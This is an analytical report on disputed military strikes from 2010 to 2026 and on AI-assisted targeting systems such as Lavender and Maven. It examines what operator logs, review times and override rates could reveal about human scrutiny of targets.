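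The transcript also shows how a warning about children came to describe possible young fighters as people passed it along. Air Force analysts in Florida were watching the same video and sending their observations to the Predator crew by chat. When they reported at least one child near a vehicle, crew members objected and doubted that children would be out at that hour. Later the crew asked whether the analysts meant toddlers or teenagers, and the two groups settled on adolescents. When the crew passed this on, someone answered over the radio that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon is just as dangerous.

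Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. Stars and Stripes notes that two children had been visible among the vehicles before the strike. McHale also blamed flawed analysis by US commanders, the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports. The crew is easier to blame, however, because its conversations were recorded and the public can examine its failings in far more detail. Investigators had to reconstruct what the command posts did or failed to do from statements and thinner records.

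The transcript shows little of the ground commander's reasoning. He depended on other people's descriptions of the video, and he ordered the strike after the crew had watched the convoy for more than three hours. It is unclear how long he weighed the report of adolescents, or whether the word "children" would have stopped him.

Much of the investigation file is public only because the Pentagon released it under freedom of information law. The ACLU hosts it in 28 parts as *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The transcript has gaps. Swanson, an anti-war campaigner, points out that drone killings leave far more documentation than most killings by police, but the public sees almost none of it.

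### The missing film of Hawija, 2015

The dispute over the strike in Hawija, Iraq, was about whether a recording still existed. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory where the Islamic State made car bombs. Munitions stored inside caused a second explosion that destroyed hundreds of buildings and killed an estimated 70 civilians, some of whom had fled to Hawija from elsewhere in Iraq.

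The next morning a Dutch F-16 flew over the site and filmed the damage. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019. In 2020 it set up an independent committee under former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager to find out why the strike had killed civilians. The committee reported on 27 January 2025 (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Netherlands Ministry of Defence receives Sorgdrager Committee report*, 2025). It found that the Netherlands had known the risks when it bombed the factory and that then defense minister Jeanine Hennis had repeatedly misinformed parliament, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

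The committee wrote all this without seeing the video. According to its letter to the minister (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025), it had learned from its sources that the video existed and had asked the ministry for it several times over a year and a half. On 24 March 2025 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the crucial video had been destroyed. Three days later the minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told parliament that staff had found it in a system at Leeuwarden air base.

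Committee members watched the film on 31 March and sharpened their conclusions. They complained that someone had withheld a crucial source from them. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025), Brekelmans's officials advised him to apologize that the ministry had not traced and shared the images earlier. "Withheld" implies intent, while "not traced" implies a messy archive. The film does not show which is right, but a record of who had copied, opened or moved the file could have.

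Several inquiries followed, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence also announced that the government's archive inspectorate would examine how it stores records from missions. *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), published in February, reconstructs how the detachment made, kept and used the images on 3 June 2015, and traces them through the ministry, the public prosecutors' investigation, an internal inquiry and the committee's own work.

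The film is mainly evidence of what the Dutch government knew after the strike, and it shows little about the approval. A Socialist Party member told Parliament that the minister and her top civil servant had seen footage of the strike and its consequences the day after the bombing, and again at a briefing on 9 June. If so, they had reason to suspect civilian deaths within a week. A Dutch officer with the coalition, the "red card holder", could refuse any strike on behalf of the Netherlands, but footage from the morning after cannot show what that officer had read about the explosives in the building or the people living nearby.

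### The Baghuz strike log, 2019

In the case of Baghuz, Syria, a unit was accused of writing false records from the start. On 18 March 2019, US aircraft bombed a crowd there during the final battle against the Islamic State. An initial military assessment put the dead at around 70. The public heard nothing until November 2021, when *The New York Times* described the strike and apparent efforts inside the Pentagon to hide how many civilians it had harmed. Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* notes that Central Command first publicly acknowledged the strikes, and 80 casualties, after the reporters had sent it their findings.

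The special operations task force in charge had treated the strike as self-defense, in support of allied Syrian fighters under attack. Self-defense strikes could skip much of the checking that planned strikes go through. An Air Force lawyer who had tried to get the case investigated later wrote that senior officials had deliberately circumvented the normal process, and accused a unit of falsifying its strike log, "clearly seeking to cover up the incidents" (quoted in the student newspaper Promethean, 2021).

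A second record, from a secure chat system, complicated the unit's version. According to the *Times*, analysts at an air base in Qatar were watching live video from another drone over Baghuz, which had a high-quality camera. After the first bomb fell, one of them asked in the chat who had dropped it, and another answered that it had hit about 50 women and children. These messages are valuable because people outside the unit that ordered the strike wrote them within moments. But they record what the analysts saw on a different screen, so they cannot establish what the ground commander was looking at.

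Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered General Michael Garrett, who ran Army Forces Command, to conduct a new review. Army Times (2021) reported that Garrett had headed Army Central Command, the Army's headquarters for the region, until ten days before the strike. In U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), Garrett describes a committee of 20 people, four of them generals, who examined the earlier reports and related evidence between December 2021 and February 2022.

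Garrett found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. The Washington Times (2022) reported that he agreed with an earlier assessment that the strike was legitimate self-defense, and wrote that the commander, "through no fault of his own", had relied on information that was not fully accurate. He found that units had broken reporting policy and delayed the civilian casualty report, but the Pentagon said there had been no cover-up. Someone who had worked on the case disputed that the report was only delayed, saying "We believe there was no reporting", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2022).

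Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement because the Pentagon classified the full review and, as Inkstick complains, the two public pages give no basic information about its methods and findings. In principle, investigators could test the allegation of false entries fairly easily by comparing the times and stated reasons in the strike log with the radio traffic, the aircraft's weapon-release data and both drones' video. Garrett's committee may have done this, but the public has only his conclusion. He was not the ideal person to ask for the public's trust, because he had been a commander in the same region until days earlier.

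### A white Corolla in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla near Kabul airport, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed almost 200 people at the airport, and US personnel had instructions, as The Dallas Express notes, to look out for a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

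The military had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. Central Command began an inquiry soon after the strike, and *The New York Times* obtained 66 partly redacted pages of it through a lawsuit. The pages show how the mistake grew. Analysts who already suspected the driver decided that a package in the car held explosives because of its size and the careful way people handled it. They took his erratic route as a sign that he was trying to avoid surveillance. These observations were accurate, but the analysts misinterpreted them. An operator log would therefore have to keep both the video and what people inferred from it.

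The pages also contain a timeline of what people learned after the strike. Analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes. Several officials and members of the strike team said in sworn statements that they knew of these reports within 20 minutes. Within three hours, analysts had assessed that at least three children were dead. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still called the strike "righteous", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had identified Ahmadi.

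Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented his separate review that November. He blamed a series of errors and found no criminal negligence, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). One error was missing a child. Said explained that the child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer had to be looking for it. He was watching a recording, knew that children had died and could replay any moment. The strike team saw the scene once, at normal speed, expecting a bomber. The video therefore shows that the information was on the screen, but not that a careful person would have noticed it.

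Said also blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, and recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the others' conclusions. His full report is classified, and JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) notes that Central Command never completed its own inquiry. The public record therefore describes the analysts' assumptions well but contains almost nothing on whether anyone questioned them before the commander ordered the strike.

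### The school in Minab, 2026

Decisions inside targeting software matter most in the latest case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base.

The evidence that a US strike hit the school is strong. Satellite images, verified videos and social media posts assembled by The New York Times (2026) indicate that a precision strike severely damaged it at around the time of attacks on the base. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day. Only the United States and a few of its allies have Tomahawks, and Israel and Iran do not. By March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that US forces were responsible, according to The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary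 inquiry says* (2026). The death toll remains uncertain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while two dozen US senators wrote in July that about 120 children and at least 175 people in all had died. The administration had neither accepted blame nor released its findings by early July, according to the Associated Press (2026), although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

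Everything known about the approval comes from unnamed officials. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had passed the building to Central Command with a code marking it as a military target. The school had once been part of the naval compound, but satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school. The senators' letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site appeared to have become a school, but did so in a digital tool that had no connection to the official targeting database. Reviewers examined the site several more times in later years, and nobody updated the entry.

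In July, CNN reported that the software had also produced warnings. Sources said senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", and that they went ahead for "expediency" at the start of the war. According to Harici, a Turkish news site, a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. That would make it much easier to establish who was responsible, if the system saved the officer's name with each target.

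How much AI contributed is in dispute. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed that the US military was using Maven in the campaign. In March, officials told the *Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was probably human. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the unpublished review blamed old intelligence and satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Both accounts could be true, since people can rely too much on software that works as designed. But "overreliance" is a claim about how people reviewed the software's output, and it cannot be checked without records of those reviews.

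The formal investigation has moved slowly. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that it would include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April. CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported in July that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers and had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and had to exclude any agency with a role in the strike. This is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency normally does the third-stage work and had supplied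 the faulty label. But another source told Cohen that both could have gone ahead, and that the agency's review could have served as evidence without deciding who was at fault.

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report, which had been nearly finished for months, until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) both carried the news.

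President Trump has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report. Whether he is right depends partly on what the targeting system saved. Investigators would naturally start with the warnings. If a warning was attached only to this building and an officer dismissed it, that would be damning. If the same warning appeared on hundreds of targets, or on the whole list, officers may have learned to click past it, and much of the blame would shift to whoever designed the alert or set the deadline. To distinguish these cases, investigators would need the exact text of the warning, which targets carried it, when it appeared, and what the officer did next.

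They would also need the history of the target's entry since at least 2019, including who revalidated it, when, and which images each person opened. A reviewer who opened a recent image and missed the fence made a different mistake from one who renewed the entry without opening any image. They would need to know whether the approval covered a single building, the whole naval compound or a long list. They would also need to know what Maven or any other software added to the entry, and whether anyone who had to decide could see the analyst's note. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) has asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. If the note never reached the screen on which an officer approved the target, the officer had no objection to overrule, and even a perfect log of that screen would not reveal that one existed.

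### The six cases and the four questions

| Case | Length of review | What was on the display | Overrides and objections | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About seven minutes for the whole event | Largely recoverable from tapes | A warning that the plane might be commercial | The captain |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Over three hours of watching; the commander's own review unknown | The drone crew's video; the commander relied on descriptions | Analysts' reports of children, which lost force on the way | The ground commander |
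| Hawija, 2015 | Not public | The recovered film covers only the aftermath | Not in the film | Coalition command, with a Dutch officer able to refuse |
| Baghuz, 2019 | Not public | In dispute | Analysts' alarm, after the first bomb | An unnamed ground commander |
| Kabul, 2021 | About eight hours of tracking; time spent on the decision not public | Video with a child briefly visible | No objection before the launch is public | An unnamed commander |
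| Minab, 2026 | Unknown | Reported warnings about old intelligence | Officers reportedly bypassed the warnings | Reportedly a senior officer, unnamed |

The column on length of review has the most gaps. The public does not know how long the person who approved the strike spent examining the target in any of the six cases. Operators watched for hours before the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, and in both cases this seems to have strengthened a mistaken belief.

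These cases suggest that an override is not always a sign of careful review. On the Vincennes, the computers showed the right altitude but the crew relied on a wrong one. In Minab, if the reports are accurate, the software flagged the target for another look and the commanders declined to take one. A count of overrides would include both as examples of human judgment. An auditor has to know what the person overruled and in which direction, because rejecting a proposed target protects civilians, while dismissing a warning puts them at risk.

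Approval is the best documented of the four, at least inside the military. Investigators easily identified Captain Rogers and the Uruzgan ground commander, and the military probably knows who the officers in the later cases were, even though the public does not. Knowing the names did little to settle responsibility, because Rogers and the Uruzgan commander both acted on bad information from others. Garrett said the same of the commander at Baghuz.

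Like the military's casualty files, these six cases include only disputed strikes, so they cannot show whether the same failings are as common in strikes that hit the right people. Drone crews may routinely dismiss doubts as the Uruzgan crew did, in which case the transcript explains much less about why this convoy was hit.

The cases are also a poor sample of disputed strikes. They overrepresent wars in which the United States or a close ally did the bombing and courts, parliaments or newspapers could force the release of documents. They leave out strikes for which no recording exists.

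## Human review in AI-assisted targeting: what is publicly known

No military appears to have published an operator log from the software that recommends its targets. Public information comes from insiders who talked to journalists, officials who defend the systems, a software company's manuals, and monitors who count deaths. Some of these sources give precise figures about speed but no direct evidence about human review.

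### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army has used at least two AI tools to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings, produced potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Lavender, which marks people, had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas.

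*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 that drew on Israeli intelligence sources, is the best-known account of how officers checked Lavender's output. Early in the war, the army broadly authorized officers to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to find out why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence, according to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, doing dozens a day, and feeling of no use "apart from being a stamp of approval". This check could catch a woman on the list, but not a man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas. Sources also said that the army routinely used unguided bombs on these low-value targets (Fortune, 2024), so a wrong approval could easily kill neighbors as well.

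This testimony is first-hand, and it is more believable because it reflects badly on the people who gave it. But the sources are anonymous, and "20 seconds" is an estimate from memory about one stage of the war. According to Common Dreams, a source called B. told +972 that verification took "just a few seconds", but B. may also be the source of the 20-second estimate. The many outlets that repeated the 20-second figure all took it from +972, so their reports don't make it more reliable.

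The Israeli military replied that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. This reply describes a rule, while the sources described what they did. Both could be true if officers ignored the rule or if the 20-second check formally met it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks whether anyone analyzes and vets a target between the machine's initial assessment and the strike. An expert interviewed by Responsible Statecraft urged policymakers to press Israel on what its human review involves.

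One Israeli intelligence officer said in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". A rough calculation makes this doubtful for Lavender. One person could check 37,000 people for 20 seconds each in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take about 12,300 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in just over three weeks. Twenty minutes may be far too little to review someone's intelligence file properly, and the list kept changing. Still, if the 20-second figure is right, the army probably could have made much longer checks.

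### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

No comparable insider account exists of how people review targets in the Maven Smart System. The most authoritative public figure on its pace comes from a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley wrote that Maven had enabled US forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Air Force Times specifies that these were the first four days of combat. The Justice Department filed the statement in June 2026 to support its request that a court dismiss an NAACP lawsuit against xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi that power the company's data centers. The department argued that the lawsuit threatened national security.

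Stanley made the statement under oath and was in a position to know, so the count is probably sound. But the statement was meant to show how much the military depended on Grok, xAI's chatbot, so he had a reason to stress speed but no reason to discuss review. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing does not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

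Grok's contribution is unclear. CSIS described Anthropic's Claude as the model that had powered Maven's language functions until then. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude to plan the first strikes on Iran, so both models may have been running. If one of them had summarized a report for a reviewer and left out a warning, an investigator would need a record of which model and version wrote the summary.

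A single team handling 2,000 targets one at a time over 96 hours would have had about 173 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target, and twenty teams nearly an hour. The Pentagon has not published the number of teams or how much of the review took place before the war.

The pace also varied widely around the average of one target every 173 seconds. On the first day, US forces hit a target about every 86 seconds. That leaves roughly 1,000 targets for the next three days, or one every 259 seconds, about a third of the first day's pace.

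Individual reviews could have varied much more. If ten teams averaged 29 minutes per target, they might have spent that long on every target, or they might have approved half of them in 20 seconds each and spent more than 57 minutes on each of the others. The total time and the number of strikes would be the same. The approval authority could also have signed a list of fifty targets at once and spent far less time on each than the teams under it.

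To distinguish these cases, an auditor would need log entries showing when each reviewer opened a nomination, which images or reports they opened, when they approved it, and whether that approval covered one target or many. The log would also need to include nominations that reviewers rejected, because Stanley's figure includes only targets that were struck. If reviewers had examined 10,000 nominations to find those 2,000, they would have had a fifth as much time for each.

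Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said it had built a system able to attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency in charge of Maven's image recognition, put the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That would be 3.6 seconds per decision for one person, or three minutes if fifty people shared the work. Both claims are about what a system can do and come from people who were proud of it, so they are weaker evidence than Stanley's count of what it did.

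A fast pace does not prove that review was superficial. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software let them spend 30 percent of their time on analysis, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets while spending the same time analyzing each one. CSIS estimates that Maven did increase targets tenfold. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, and nobody has published figures showing whether the time saved went into closer review. Commanders may have used all of it to strike faster, and may also have cut the time spent reviewing each target.

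### What officials say about human decisions

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator has always been in the loop when the department uses autonomous capabilities, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible. These are statements of policy, and there is no public evidence that Maven has launched a strike without human approval. But they concern who decides and who is responsible, and would be true even if an officer approved each target in 20 seconds.

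Members of Congress have little independent information about human review in AI-assisted targeting. In March 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*) that Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said, adding that his plate was full and he was not looking for such detail. Adam Smith, the committee's leading Democrat, wanted much more information and promised to push for classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human is always in the loop. NOTUS doesn't report his basis for this, and Rogers's answer suggests that the committee had not seen records that could confirm it.

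Oliverio reported that witnesses at the September hearing on the speed of AI targeting also told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed what lawmakers should still ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

The software may also reduce the number of steps people perform. In the usual description of Maven, such as Vision of Humanity's, an officer reviews the system's recommendations and either authorizes the strike or forwards the target package for further approval. But Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that, according to Palantir's representatives, the platform can also connect the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves a target. In one example, the platform sent the target directly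 to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's head of UK defense said that customers decide how much to automate, within the law.

These are a supplier's descriptions of what its product can do, and they don't show how any military uses it in combat. If a military did work this way, fewer people would handle a target between approval and launch. In Uruzgan in 2010, the pilots, analysts and commanders left a transcript because they had to talk to each other. A pilot who receives coordinates automatically may have nobody to ask, so the approval screen might be the only place where anyone could express doubt.

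### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

If review times are secret, the number of civilians killed is a possible substitute. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to use it. The study focuses on Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle air base in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the program. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

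The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

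Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes, but the minimum number of deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). The base is small, and if the true share had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about a quarter of the time.

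The study lists several other possible causes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The rule change came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser standard. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven would better separate the effects of Maven from those of the rule change, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare.

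It is also hard to establish who carried out a strike in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad counting rules can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. It also notes a reason to count broadly, which is that the United States has passed off its own covert strikes as other countries'. The new study seems to count broadly, because its minimum totals add up to 104 deaths in four years, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* had estimated 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only declared or likely US actions.

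The biggest problem is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers cannot compare strikes that relied on Maven with strikes in the same months that did not. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026, The Intercept version) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths.

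Civilian death counts provide little evidence of how carefully officers reviewed targets. More civilians could have died because officers approved Maven's suggestions without checking them, or because they checked carefully but applied a looser rule for approving strikes. A fall in deaths would not have shown careful review either, because an accurate system could have reduced deaths even if officers were careless.

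Data on the software's errors would be more useful if investigators also had a record of overrides. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's figure fell to 30 percent in snow. If many of those errors were false alarms, attentive reviewers should have rejected a large share of the software's suggestions, and a log showing almost no rejections would suggest that reviewers were not checking carefully. If Maven mostly missed tanks, the log would be much less useful to an auditor, because reviewers cannot reject a target that the software never suggested.

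### Which strikes used AI?

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

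When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much less reassuring, because investigators are unlikely to find signs of AI in files that do not record its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

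One possible explanation is that the record doesn't exist. Another is that it is in the targeting software, where staff who answer questions about civilian harm cannot search it or match it to a particular strike. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products generated by AI. If a label like this had stayed with the target from the first detection to the strike, Central Command might have been able to answer the question in minutes.

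### The logs Maven may already keep

Maven runs on Palantir's platform, according to company documents that CSIS reviewed. Palantir publishes manuals for Foundry, its general data platform, which reliably describe what the commercial product can record but not how the military has set up Maven.

According to Palantir's *Audit logs*, the platform's audit log records every action a user takes, along with the user, the time, and the resources involved. This includes loading data for a user, so in principle the log could show that an officer's account loaded a satellite image at 14:02.

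A separate action log records decisions, such as changing the status of an item. Palantir's *Action log* lists the details each entry must contain, including the user, the time, the version of the action and the items changed. If a user closes ten alerts at once, the log creates one entry linked to all ten. If target approvals work the same way, an auditor could easily see that someone had approved fifty targets in one action.

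An auditor could combine the two logs to compare when an officer loaded a file with when they approved the target, which would give an upper limit on the length of that review. However, the action log has gaps. Administrators must turn it on for each type of action, and it does not add entries for earlier decisions. It records only successful actions, so it would omit an approval that the software blocked. An officer who opened a target, had doubts and closed it would also leave no entry in the action log, although the audit log might show that they had opened it.

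The customer, presumably the military in Maven's case, controls access to the audit log. Palantir advises limiting access to people with the necessary security qualifications, because the log can contain personal details and users' searches. An administrator has to grant permission to export it. These restrictions are sensible for security, but they let the institution under scrutiny decide who may read the evidence. Nothing public indicates that Congress or any outside monitor has seen these logs.

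A customer can set exported copies of the audit log to expire after at most 730 days. At that maximum, the copied entries from the night al-Rawi died would have disappeared at the start of February 2026, about five weeks before Airwars published its investigation. Investigators would then have had to rely on the original archive, if it still existed.

### Ukraine's videos of successful strikes

Ukraine collects records of strikes on a very large scale. Under a government scheme, drone units upload video of their hits, and officials check the footage and award points based on the type of target. Units can spend the points on new drones and other equipment, which gives them a strong incentive to save the video and submit it promptly.

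When a pilot steers a small attack drone through its onboard camera, the video may be close to what the pilot saw, so it can help an investigator establish what was on the display. But the officials who check the video want to know whether the drone hit a valid target, which doesn't require them to find out who approved the attack or how long anyone had studied the target beforehand.

The scheme also rewards only hits. A pilot who turns away because the figure on the screen might be a farmer earns no points, and the unit has no reason to upload the video. The archive could therefore hold videos of many thousands of attacks but hardly any of decisions not to attack. An auditor would need the latter to judge whether pilots were exercising restraint.

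## Experiments on whether review times and override rates reveal real scrutiny

Even a complete operator log, including the rejections missing from Ukraine's video archive, would need interpreting. Fast approvals and few rejections suggest that operators are approving nominations without real scrutiny, but this is hard to check in a war because often nobody knows which nominations were wrong. Researchers running an experiment know which ones are wrong because they invent the targets and decide when the machine's advice will be false.

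### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an airplane belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants learned which features to compare, such as the shape of the wing tips and tail, and practiced five times with feedback. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten planes with partly or wholly hidden features. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

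People switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when AI gave the advice, the people least familiar with AI switched 19 percent of the time, those moderately familiar 29 percent, and the most familiar 22 percent. They interpret the middle group's higher rate as the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about AI to be impressed by it but not enough to doubt it.

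Switching may have been reasonable, though. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice planes right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice, so the experiment measures willingness to defer better than carelessness.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted, and after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets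 and 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had supposedly been well tested, while civilians switched at almost the same rate either way.

This is the best evidence that future officers are less prone to automation bias than other people their age. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified 77 percent of practice planes correctly, against 52 percent for the civilians, and took the survey three years after them.

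Another of the study's results, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, is harder to accept. According to the paper, this figure covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the design would have given the 702 civilians about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total, and the reported count is 1,592. For the cadets, the equivalent numbers are 524 and 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If so, someone who answered correctly, received the AI's confirmation and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. An auditor could make a similar mistake with a log of only final decisions, because it would not show whether a reviewer had agreed with the machine from the start or given in to it.

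People deferred to the AI much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which simulated drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight gray images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, but they did not know its responses were random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

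When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. If they had reversed that often regardless of who was right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent, so they were still slightly able to tell when the robot was wrong. Participants who reversed had also been less sure of their first answer. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to copy military procedures. Their task made people rely on a fading memory they could not check, which would make almost anyone easier to persuade.

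People may not notice or admit that they are deferring to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with an ethical dilemma, none of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. This does not contradict the memory study, because the tasks were different. But asking a reviewer "did you just trust the machine?" is unlikely to tell an investigator much.

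### What an override rate hides

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as people's ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. An override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes, does not measure this ability.

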